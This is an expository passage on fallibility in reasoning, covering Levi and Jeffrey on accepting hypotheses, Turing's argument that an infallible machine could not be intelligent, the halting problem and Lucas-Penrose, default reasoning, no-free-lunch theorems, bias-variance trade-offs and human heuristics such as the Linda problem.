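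A high probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceptance under Levi's rule. At q = 0.1 the investigators don't accept "it wasn't the cream", which has a probability of 0.95, but at q = 1 they accept "the chicken" at 0.6. Seidenfeld points out that the boldest inquirer may accept an answer that is only slightly more probable than its rivals. If the chicken had a probability of 0.26 and each other dish just under 0.25, an inquirer with q = 1 would accept "the chicken" despite a 74 per cent chance of being wrong. This seems much too rash for a belief, though it might be sensible to test the chicken first.

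The answer also depends on which question the inquirer asks. Kyburg's lottery has a thousand tickets, so if we ask which one will win, every ticket has P = M = 0.001. Levi's rule then rejects none of them, which avoids the absurd conclusion that they will all lose. But if we ask only whether ticket 17 will win, there are two possible answers, each with M = 0.5, and an inquirer with q = 0.7 accepts that it will lose. Asking the same question about each of the other tickets leads to the absurd conclusion again. Levi would say that the inquirer must first decide which question matters, but that decision, like the choice of q, doesn't come from the evidence.

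### Probabilities without acceptance

Levi assumes that inquirers accept answers. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already rejected that assumption in response to Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists have to make ethical judgments because they accept hypotheses that no evidence fully verifies, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should only assign probabilities and leave the decisions to others.

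His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The same evidence might justify injecting the monkey but not the child, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe will fail one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, since it would be too strict for every less serious use. If the scientist instead reports a probability, the doctor and the vet can each weigh it against what they stand to lose.

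Jeffrey also showed how someone can act without accepting any hypothesis. A skater might think there is an 80% chance that the ice on a lake is thick enough. If an afternoon's skating is worth 1 and a soaking is worth −1, the expected value of trying is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the skater should try even without being certain about the ice.

A reasoner who followed Jeffrey's advice would never accept a falsehood, because it would never accept anything. This is an exception to the claim that informative answers must carry a risk of error. But it removes only errors of acceptance, and one skater in five still falls in if the skater's probabilities are right.

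Some philosophers reply that inquiry requires acceptance. Rudner had argued that even reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right one. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them probabilities.

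Evidence raises a similar problem. The usual Bayesian method is to treat an observation as certain and then update everything else, which looks like accepting the observation. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, defends a kind of Bayesianism that can also use uncertain evidence. Suppose a laboratory finds bacteria in a sample with a smudged label, and the investigators are 90 per cent sure that it came from the chicken. If the chicken would have a probability of 0.95 were the sample from the chicken and 0.3 otherwise, its new probability is

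0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885

They never have to treat the label as settled. But nobody can leave every question open. Forty yes-or-no questions have about a trillion possible combinations of answers, so a reasoner with limited memory has to treat some of the questions as settled, or at least assume that many have no bearing on one another. This need for acceptance comes from fallibility by limits, and a reasoner with unlimited resources might not have it.

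In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1960), Levi defended acceptance as a legitimate aim in its own right. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962), he argued that accepting a hypothesis need not mean acting on it for some practical purpose. On his view, the harm of a mistaken belief is a loss to inquiry, and that loss is the same whether the patient is a child or a monkey.

But belief and action are hard to separate in Levi's own theory. According to Seidenfeld, once inquirers fully believe something, they no longer treat its falsehood as a serious possibility in any decision, including practical ones. If the wedding investigators accept "the chicken", they will see no danger in serving the leftover salad, though a moment earlier it had a 20 per cent chance of being the cause. The risk is still there, but they leave it out of their calculations, whereas Jeffrey's method would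 include it.

Levi answered that beliefs can be certain and still be open to revision. As Olsson (2006) recounts in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, Levi began as a fallibilist but gave up the doctrine in the 1970s, while still holding that people should change their minds when they have good reason to. People can then correct a mistake later, but this doesn't undo any harm the mistake has already caused.

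The dispute is still open. Lance, in *Subjective Probability and Acceptance*, attributes to Maher, Kaplan and de Sousa the middle position that acceptance has no role in rational decisions but matters for judging knowledge claims and justifying theories. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's recent defenders have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Levi. Jeffrey seems right that a probability is enough for actions such as skating or giving a vaccine, provided someone can work out that probability.

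### Epistemic risk

More recent philosophers have found a version of James's conflict in degrees of belief. A probability can be more or less accurate even if nobody accepts the claim it is about. One common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between the probability and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. Someone who gives a probability of 0.5 to the chicken being the cause has a penalty of 0.25 whether or not it was. At 0.9, the penalty is 0.01 if the chicken was the cause and 0.81 if it wasn't. The philosopher Boris Babic measures the riskiness of a set of probabilities by how much accuracy a person could lose by holding them.

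*Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) uses the same framework to interpret James's two commands, treating accurate belief as the only thing to seek and inaccurate belief as the only thing to avoid. Some philosophers argue that reason permits different attitudes to the risk of inaccuracy. If so, two people could reasonably reach different probabilities from the same evidence, one close to the middle and the other more extreme.

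This freedom has a limit. Under the squared penalty, someone who already thinks the chicken has a 0.6 chance expects a penalty of 0.24 from reporting 0.6, 0.25 from reporting 0.5 and 0.33 from reporting 0.9. Reporting a more cautious or a bolder figure than they believe raises the penalty they expect. Attitudes to risk therefore matter most at the beginning, before a person has any probabilities to calculate with.

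Strong evidence also reduces the effect of that first choice. Suppose one person gives a hypothesis a probability of 50 per cent and another, more sceptical, gives it 10 per cent. Evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false moves them to about 99.9 and 99.1 per cent. Evidence that is only twice as likely moves them to about 67 and 18 per cent, so only the first person thinks the hypothesis is probably true.

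## Turing on why an infallible machine could not be intelligent, 1947 to 1951

James thought that people must decide how much error to risk for the sake of truth. In the 1940s Alan Turing argued that anyone building a thinking machine has to take a similar risk. Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician who had worked out in 1936 what it means to compute something by fixed rules. After the war he designed a computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* quotes his design report, where he wrote that a machine could probably show intelligence, for example at chess, "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes". He explained why in 1947, at the end of a lecture to the London Mathematical Society.

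### The plea for fair play

In the lecture, Turing said he wanted a machine that could learn from experience by altering its own instructions, like a pupil who learns much from his master but adds much more by his own work. He then considered an argument that no machine could be intelligent:

1. For certain systems of logic, no machine can sort all the provable formulas from the unprovable ones.
2. A machine built for this task must therefore sometimes fail to give an answer.
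3. A mathematician faced with a difficult formula can look for new methods of proof, and so ought eventually to reach a decision about any formula.
4. Mathematicians can therefore do something that no machine can.

Turing replied that the machine's builders could arrange for it to give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. People tend to overlook those blunders and give the mathematicians another chance, but they would probably show a machine "no mercy". He asked for "fair play" and concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that several theorems establish almost exactly that, but they don't determine how much intelligence a machine could show if it made no pretence of infallibility.

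Turing was right that it is unfair to compare a machine that must never make a mistake with a mathematician who is allowed to make many. But whether the theorems support his conclusion that an infallible machine could not be intelligent depends on what they rule out.

### Why a machine must sometimes be wrong or silent

The best-known theorem of this kind is about whether programs halt. Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. Suppose a program looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that there is no such number, so the program halts only if the conjecture is false. A perfect test for halting would settle that conjecture and many others.

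Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof that no such test exists. Suppose someone offers us a tester, T, which takes any program and its input and answers "halts" or "runs forever". We can use T to write a new program, Q, which takes the text of any program P and does the following:

1. Q asks T whether P halts when its input is P's own text.
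2. If T answers "halts", Q goes into an endless loop.
3. If T answers "runs forever", Q stops.

We run Q on its own text. If T outputs "halts", Q loops forever, so T is wrong. If T outputs "runs forever", Q halts, so T is wrong again. The only other possibility is that T never outputs an answer. Q then waits forever, so T has failed to give the correct answer, "runs forever".

The proof doesn't depend on how T works, so it applies to cleverer designs too. A better tester might be right about Q, but we could use that tester to write another program on which it fails for the same reason.

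Testers can fail in different ways. One tester could run each program and answer "halts" if it stops. This tester is never wrong, but it never answers when a program runs forever. We could improve it by having it answer "runs forever" whenever a program returns to exactly the same state as before, since the program must then repeat itself. It would still never be wrong, and it would answer more often. Another tester could run each program for a billion steps and answer "runs forever" if it hasn't stopped by then. This tester always answers, but it is wrong about every program that stops later.

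Hamkins and Nenu point out that neither this proof nor the term "halting problem" appears in Turing's 1936 paper. His machines printed endless strings of digits and were not designed to halt. He proved that no machine can determine whether any given machine will print digits forever, then showed that no machine can sort all provable formulas from unprovable ones. Stephen Kleene published the halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit, because one of the problems he proved unsolvable translates easily into the halting problem.

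### Gauss's shortcut

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing wrote that the argument against machine intelligence depends on the machine never making mistakes, and that "this is not a requirement for intelligence". He illustrated this with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a small boy. A teacher asked for the sum 15 + 18 + 21 + ... + 54, and Gauss immediately wrote down 483. The numbers go up in equal steps, so their average is halfway between the first and the last, and there are 14 of them:

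14 × (15 + 54) ÷ 2 = 483

Turing then imagined the children doing several sums. The first five all go up in equal steps, but the sixth is

23 + 34 + 45 + 56 + 67 + 78 + 89 + 100 + 112 + 122 + ... + 199

The steps are all 11 except around the ninth number, which is 112 instead of 111. If Gauss didn't notice, he would count 17 numbers and calculate

17 × (23 + 199) ÷ 2 = 1,887

The true sum is 1,888. Turing said that the less intelligent children would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because they would have added the numbers one by one.

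Gauss's formula is a valid deduction for numbers that go up in equal steps. His leap was to assume, after five such sums and a glance at the sixth, that the numbers in the sixth did too. This habit makes him fast, but here it gives him the wrong answer. Adding 17 numbers one by one takes 16 additions, and checking that the steps are equal takes 16 subtractions, so a pupil who always checked would save very little work.

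The example shows that an intelligent person can make a mistake that a less intelligent one would avoid, but not that intelligence requires mistakes. If Gauss had taken the time to check the steps, he would have noticed the 112 and added 1 to his answer, and nobody would have thought him less clever. His mistake is an example of fallibility by limits.

The same is true of Turing's remark about chess. Chess has finitely many possible positions, so a machine with unlimited time and memory could work out the best move in each. The halting theorem doesn't rule this out. Real machines make mistakes at chess because they can't search that far.

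### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

Turing returned to the subject in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper in which he proposed the imitation game, where an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. He considered the objection that machines can't make mistakes. He thought it confused errors of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine do something it was not designed to do, with errors of conclusion, in which the machine's output is a false statement. A machine in perfect working order could still make errors of conclusion, for example by repeatedly typing "0 = 1".

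Better engineering can reduce errors of functioning without affecting errors of conclusion. The tester that gives up after a billion steps may have no fault, but some of its answers will be false. Turing's more realistic example was a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction. He said we must expect this method to give wrong results occasionally. People make the same kind of mistake. Turing wrote that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

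Turing also thought that learned processes never give the right result with complete certainty, because "if they did they could not be unlearnt". But a child who has learned the correct rule for adding fractions will get the right answer whenever she follows it, even though she could later forget the rule or replace it with a worse one. A machine's ability to revise what it has learned means that its rules aren't guaranteed to be right, but it doesn't show that any of them are wrong.

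In one of Turing's imaginary conversations, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds the reply is 105,621, but the correct answer is 105,721. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would give some wrong answers on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. Deliberate errors like these make a machine seem more human, but they are not evidence that intelligence needs error.

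### Lucas and Penrose

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas drew a very different conclusion from the same group of theorems. Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that they prove minds are not machines. He relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system of rules that includes simple arithmetic, a formula G that in effect means "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, so G is true.

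Lucas's argument has four steps:

1. A machine follows definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true correspond to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine can't produce the system's G as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The person's mind is therefore not that machine, and the same argument works against any other machine.

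Adding G to the machine's rules doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new G of its own.

In 1950 Turing had already given two replies to arguments like this. The first was that people often give wrong answers themselves, so they have little reason to be pleased when a machine does. The second was that a person who outwits one machine hasn't outwitted all of them, and another machine may be cleverer. Lucas answered that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He argued that if a mind can do even one trivial thing that a given machine can't, the mind is not that machine.

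The weakness is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. If the system is supposed to describe the person's reasoning, they have to know that their own reasoning is consistent. But Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* traces this objection to Hartley Rogers and Hilary Putnam, who raised it before Lucas's paper appeared.

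The halting tester has the same problem. While T has given no answer about Q, we can be sure that Q will run forever, and that we have found an answer T can't, only if we know that T never gives a false answer. If T outputs "runs forever" next year, Q will stop and our answer will have been wrong.

Lucas replied that people can argue informally for their own consistency from outside any formal system, and must assume it to think at all. But having to assume something doesn't make it true. He also argued that people are not inconsistent machines, because they withdraw a contradiction when they notice it. He called them "not so much inconsistent as fallible" and compared their contradictions to a machine's occasional malfunctions. Turing's distinction suggests that this comparison is incomplete, because Gauss's usual method was working normally when he wrote 1,887.

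Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, describes two replies critics have made to Lucas. People might be consistent machines without knowing it, or they might be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem excludes neither possibility, though Lucas's argument needs both excluded. Gödel said in 1972 that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, although nobody could prove it equivalent. According to Krajewski, most mathematical logicians now think Lucas's argument is wrong.

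The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. In the later version, he supposes that some formal system F captures all of a person's mathematical reasoning. The person knows that this reasoning is sound (it proves only truths), so F must be sound too. F also remains sound if we add the statement that it captures the person's reasoning. The person can then see that the enlarged system's Gödel formula is true, but the system can't prove it. This contradicts the assumption that F captured all of the person's reasoning.

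This argument requires mathematicians to know that they are sound, and their record gives reason to doubt that they do. Drew McDermott's example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough to colour any map without neighbouring regions matching. Percy Heawood found the flaw 11 years later. (The theorem is true, but Kempe hadn't proved it.) Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such mistakes and that only "unassailable" truths matter for his argument. McDermott thought this reply too vague. It also would have given a mathematician in 1885 no way to distinguish Kempe's proof from an unassailable one.

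Penrose's argument may also rule out too much. Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, notes that Penrose admitted it works almost unchanged against "oracle machines", imaginary devices that can answer questions no computer can, such as which programs halt. If the mind can't be even an oracle machine, it is hard to say what kind of thing it could be, and Penrose called the result "rather alarming".

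According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing held after the war that Gödel's theorem becomes irrelevant once we accept that mathematicians make mistakes. Davis has endorsed this view and Penrose rejects it. It would be more accurate to say that the theorem then no longer distinguishes people from machines. It still implies that any machine must sometimes give a wrong answer or none, but no one has shown that the same isn't true of people.

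### Silence as an alternative to error

The theorems rule out a machine that always answers and is always right, but not one that is never wrong and often gives no answer. Turing described such a machine in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on BBC radio in about 1951. The machine tests whether a formula is provable or disprovable in the system of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. If the formula is neither, the machine runs forever without producing a result. He thought this was not very different from the behaviour of mathematicians, who had by then worked for hundreds of years on Fermat's last theorem without settling it.

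By that comparison, an intelligent machine can stay silent for a long time. The claim that an infallible machine can't be intelligent therefore needs another premise, such as that an intelligent machine must answer every question. More recent theorems do assume a machine that always answers, but defining intelligence that way would exclude every mathematician.

Turing suggested a better premise in the radio talk, that the danger of making mistakes is "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to hit upon an entirely new method. His evidence was that the most reliable people don't usually find really new methods. He gave no figures, and the reason could instead be that cautious people try fewer new ideas. Even if bold people make more mistakes, some might avoid asserting anything false by checking their ideas first.

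Turing's own writings contain examples of this. In a wartime letter to the mathematician Max Newman, which Copeland quotes, he explained that mathematicians hit on a proof and afterwards check whether it works. In 1950 Turing suggested trying numbers at random to find one between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The answer is 81, because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. Only about one guess in 150 is right, but anyone who checks each guess before answering never gives a wrong answer.

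In the same paper Turing pointed out that a reasoner using a system of logic has a very large number of permissible steps to choose from. These choices, he wrote, make the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", not between a sound reasoner and a fallacious one. A machine limited to valid steps could therefore be brilliant at finding proofs, and its bad choices would waste time but never make it assert a falsehood. This seems to contradict what he said in 1947, unless he meant only that people who punish every mistake will discourage a machine from trying anything new.

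A stronger argument for Turing's premise concerns the methods of checking themselves. In the letter to Newman he wrote that "not one but many methods of checking up are needed", because no single system of logic covers every method of proof. Suppose a machine checks its proofs with a consistent system S. To settle a formula that S can neither prove nor disprove, it has to adopt a stronger system. But S can't prove that the stronger system is consistent, because that would also prove that S is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem forbids. Nothing the machine has proved so far guarantees that the stronger system is safe, so adopting it is a leap.

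The machine might not detect a bad choice. Lucas discussed a proposal by Rogers for a machine that adds unproved statements to its axioms and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas pointed out that such a machine might add the denial of its own Gödel formula. That denial is false if the system is consistent, but it never produces a contradiction, so the machine would keep it.

Copeland thinks learning new methods was Turing's real answer to the mathematical objection. On this reading, a mind is equivalent to one machine at each stage of its life, but becomes a different machine whenever it learns a new method of proof. Gödel noted that this idea has a limit, because if the overall plan for moving from one machine to the next is mechanical, a single machine is equivalent to the whole series. The theorem then applies to that machine, so however much it learns, it must sometimes give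 a wrong answer or none, though it need not be wrong if every new system it adopts happens to be sound.

A machine can be fallible without being intelligent. Turing imagined one that eventually makes every possible statement. It would state every truth but probably about as many falsehoods, so its verdicts would be worthless. He expected an intelligent machine to be right more often, and to learn from experience instead of repeating the same sort of mistake.

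Outside mathematics, the case for Turing's conclusion is stronger and doesn't depend on Gödel. A machine that asserted only what its evidence guaranteed could never assert, to use Hume's example, that the next loaf of bread will nourish anyone. It could still offer that as a conjecture. Turing thought conjectures were important because they suggest useful lines of research, and he thought they did no harm "provided it is made clear which are proved facts and which are conjectures". A machine that always labelled its guesses could be very useful without ever asserting a falsehood, but someone would still have to decide whether to act on them.

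## Default reasoning, learning bias and mental shortcuts, 1974 to 2020

Turing wanted machines to label their guesses, but machines also have to act, usually before they have proof. In the 1970s, programmers found that even simple common sense requires jumping to conclusions. Machine learning researchers soon found that learning from examples requires something similar, while psychologists argued over whether people's mental shortcuts are flaws or sensible ways to save effort.

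### Rules with exceptions

Most birds fly, but penguins and ostriches don't. In *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), the computer scientist Raymond Reiter explained why such exceptions are awkward for ordinary logic. If a program contains the rule "all birds fly", adding a penguin that can't fly produces a contradiction. The programmer could instead write "all birds fly except penguins, ostriches and so on". But if the program is told only that Tweety is a bird, it can't conclude that she flies, because it has no information to prove that she isn't a penguin, an ostrich or anything else on the list.

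Reiter's solution was a default rule:

If x is a bird, and you cannot prove that x is one of the exceptions, conclude that x flies.

The program tries to prove that Tweety is an exception, fails, and concludes that she flies. This is a leap, because Tweety could still be a penguin. If someone then tells the program that she is one, the rule no longer applies and the program must withdraw its conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, because a new fact can remove a conclusion as well as add one.

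A system that may have to withdraw conclusions must keep records. Reiter imagined an automated travel consultant that assumes a customer is starting from Palo Alto, plans a trip, and then learns that the customer is starting from Los Angeles. It needs to change the first leg and perhaps the last, but not the rest. To know which parts to change, it must have recorded the assumptions behind each one.

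Some defaults are much safer than others. If Air Canada's timetable shows no direct flight from Vancouver to Moscow, travellers conclude that there isn't one. The airline couldn't list every route it doesn't fly. This default is very reliable if the timetable is complete, but useless if the airline has left out half its flights.

Two defaults can also conflict. *A plausible intelligence is a fallible intelligence* (Morado, 2025) gives the standard example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose a program assumes by default that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not. If it applies the Quaker rule first, it concludes that Nixon was a pacifist, which blocks the other rule. If it applies the Republican rule first, it concludes the opposite. In 1978 Reiter called this dependence on order "clearly unacceptable".

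*A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979) sets out a formal system in which the same facts and defaults can support more than one set of beliefs. For example, if Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, then Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, is a pacifist in one set and not in the other. A bold reasoner picks one set and may be wrong, while a cautious one believes only what the sets have in common and so draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

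Morado argues that an agent that waited for a complete description of the universe before concluding anything would not survive, so a rational agent with limited abilities must draw some conclusions it may later have to withdraw. He points out that these conclusions need not be wrong. The argument therefore shows that a practical reasoner must be fallible, but not that it must often be mistaken.

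Reiter also noticed that a program can't always determine whether a default applies. It applies only if the program can't prove an exception, and in a rich enough logic no method can always establish that something is unprovable. A real program has to stop searching at some point and assume there is no exception if it hasn't found one, much like the halting tester that gives up after a billion steps. Limited time could therefore lead it to conclude that Tweety flies, even though its own facts imply that she is a penguin and a longer search would have proved it.

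### The cost of finding the best explanation

Limited time also affects abduction. Suppose a doctor wants to find the combination of illnesses that best explains a patient's symptoms. With 100 possible illnesses, each present or absent, there are 2^100 combinations. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

Tom Bylander and three colleagues proved in 1991 that the problem is "NP-hard" in general. This means that any method that solved every case quickly, by skipping most of the combinations, could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but no one has proved it.

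Josephson and Josephson (1994), in *The computational complexity of abduction*, give three main reasons why abduction, or finding the best explanation, is hard. Some hypotheses are incompatible with each other, some cancel each other's effects, and the explanation has to be the most plausible one. Without the first two, finding an explanation is easy. A doctor, for example, can start with every possible illness and cross off, one at a time, any that isn't needed to explain the symptoms.

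But this may not find the best explanation. Suppose a patient has a fever and a rash. Flu would explain the fever, an allergy the rash, and measles both. If the doctor crosses off measles first, flu and an allergy remain, and both are needed. If the doctor crosses off flu first, they can cross off the allergy too, leaving only measles. Both procedures are fast, but if measles is the most plausible explanation, only the second one finds it.

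Some cognitive scientists hoped that the mind avoids the problem by settling for approximately the best explanation. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, reply that it is also NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is close to the highest, or even one whose probability reaches a fixed target, however low. Approximate methods often work well in practice, but only on problems with a helpful structure, such as a network of causes and effects with few loops.

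If the computer scientists are right, a reasoner that must be fast on every problem will sometimes miss the best explanation or give none. This is good evidence for fallibility by limits, because it applies to any brain or computer. But the proof concerns the hardest cases, which a reasoner might rarely meet. A reasoner that misses the best explanation might also still be right, since the patient might really have flu and an allergy.

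### Why a learner needs a bias

A programmer who writes a default rule about birds already knows about birds, but a machine that learns from examples has to find its own rules. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that if such a machine chooses rules only by whether they fit its examples, it can't classify anything it hasn't seen. He used "bias" to mean any other reason to prefer one rule to another.

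We can illustrate this with an example adapted from Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. A bowl of oatmeal can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. A learner has tried six of them. The four cold kinds were not tasty, and the two hot, dull kinds were. The learner has not tried the two hot, bright kinds, one smelly and one not. There are four possibilities for those two:

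| Which untried kinds are tasty | Errors if the learner answers "both" | Errors if it answers "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 2 |
| Only the smelly one | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other one | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

All four possibilities fit the six bowls. Each untried kind is tasty in two of the possibilities and not in the other two, so the learner has no reason to favour either answer. If it answers only when all four possibilities give the same answer, it will never be wrong, but it can answer only about the six kinds it has already tasted.

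A bias lets a learner choose between rules that fit the examples equally well. A learner that considers only rules about a single feature will find that just one fits, "hot oatmeal is tasty", and will predict that both untried kinds are tasty. Another learner may prefer the rule "oatmeal is tasty if it is hot and dull" and predict that neither is. Both rules fit all six bowls, so neither learner can tell from the bowls which bias is better.

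### No free lunch

The bottom row of the table is a small case of the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. If there are two possible labels, every learner labels half of the unseen cases correctly, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the cases.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give another example in which someone predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Every method is right every day in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every day in the remaining one. This is true even of the perverse method of predicting a tasty breakfast because the last two were bad.

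The theorem does not imply that all learners are equally good in practice. Its average treats every possible world as equally likely, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nobody has given a good reason for this. The assumption amounts to tossing a fair coin for each bowl to decide how it tastes, which makes learning impossible because the bowls already tried carry no information about the others.

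There is also evidence that our world isn't like that. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measured how far data can be compressed, which almost always requires patterns in the data. The chance of shortening a random file by 100 bits is less than 1 in 10^29. But Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the labels in most of the real datasets they tried, including image collections and tables of numbers.

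They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns. Networks designed for images could learn from tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, and even untrained language models had a bias towards simple number sequences. This bias helps when many of the world's patterns are simple. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues more generally that how well a learner generalises depends on how closely its biases match the real world.

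This explains why learners have done well, but it can't guarantee that they will continue to. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that the same theorem applies to learning which bias to use. In its example, an infinite population of creatures faces one question a day, each with 19 possible answers. Each creature is born with an answer to every question, and dies if it answers wrongly. If every possible set of answers is equally common at the start, the creatures that survive the first three days have answered three questions correctly, but only 1 in 19 of them survives the fourth.

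Natural selection can therefore improve the creatures' guesses about new questions only if the population is biased from the start, for example if simple rules are more common than complicated ones. Defending a bias by its past success is circular in the way Hume described. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend a bias towards short programs that can use all the information already available, but no computer can carry out the ideal version of their method.

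The need for bias is mainly a case of fallibility by logic, since neither unlimited computing power nor greater intelligence would help the oatmeal learner. The theorem's figure of one half depends on the uniform average, so it is not an error rate for the world we live in. Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose stating the bias openly and asking how well a method performs if that bias suits the problem. A learner can then have a mathematical guarantee, but it is only as reliable as the assumption that the bias suits the problem.

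### Bias and variance

Statisticians use "bias" for a different thing, the gap between the truth and the average answer a method would give over many samples. Variance measures how much the answer changes from one sample to another. To see how the two combine, we can split the error in any estimate into two parts:

estimate − truth = (estimate − average estimate) + (average estimate − truth)

If we square both sides and average over all samples, the cross term disappears, because the estimates' distances above and below their own average cancel out. This leaves

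expected squared error = variance + bias²

Suppose a new restaurant deserves a score of 4.0, the average restaurant in the city deserves 3.5, and individual diners' scores have a variance of 1. We could estimate the restaurant's score using the average of its reviews, the city average, or the midpoint of the two.

| Method | Bias² | Variance with 2 reviews | Total error with 2 reviews | Total error with 100 reviews |
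|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Midpoint | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.065 |
| City average only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With two reviews, the unbiased method, which relies on the reviews alone, is the worst of the three. Ignoring the reviews is better, and using the midpoint is best. With 100 reviews, the unbiased method is best. Predicting the next diner's score would add 1 to every total, because none of the methods can remove the disagreement among diners.

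This is fallibility by limits, and the limit is the amount of data. A learner with few examples must accept some error from variance, bias or both. With more data, it can reduce both.

In learning theory, overfitting means doing much better on the training examples than on new cases, and underfitting means doing badly even on the training examples. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, the theory can guarantee against either one but not both. They add that it is still unclear whether the usual explanations of how learners avoid overfitting apply to practical neural networks.

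### Shortcuts that mislead

Meanwhile, psychologists were studying biases in people. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1974 that people judge probabilities using a few mental shortcuts, which are often useful but cause predictable mistakes. One shortcut is to judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how much they resemble its typical members.

*Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* (2025) describes their best-known test of this, from 1983. Participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They then ranked several statements by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Eighty-five per cent ranked the second statement higher. When participants instead rated each statement from 1 to 9, 82 per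 cent still made the mistake, and the average ratings were 3.5 for the first and 5.6 for the second.

Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People can see this without knowing anything about Linda, so the mistake is not an unavoidable result of going beyond the evidence. Avoiding it doesn't take much computation either.

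The wording seems to matter a great deal. When the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer made clear in a 1999 study that they were asking about numbers of people, only 13 per cent of participants made the mistake. Some people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer is reasonable. In a 2021 study by Polakow and colleagues, the rate was 61 per cent with one way of answering and 32 per cent with another. But when Kahneman and Hertwig ran experiments together after the 1999 study, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, they still found the mistake in some versions that asked about numbers.

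Whether people are reasoning badly or misunderstanding the question, their mistake on the Linda problem looks like a human quirk and gives no reason to think that every intelligent system must make it.

### Shortcuts that help

Gigerenzer argued that shortcuts can be more accurate than methods that use all the information. One of his examples is "take the best", a rule that decides on a single clue without weighing it against others. To judge which of two cities is larger, you check the most reliable clue first, such as whether each city is a national capital. If only one is, you choose that city and stop. If both or neither are, you try the next most reliable clue.

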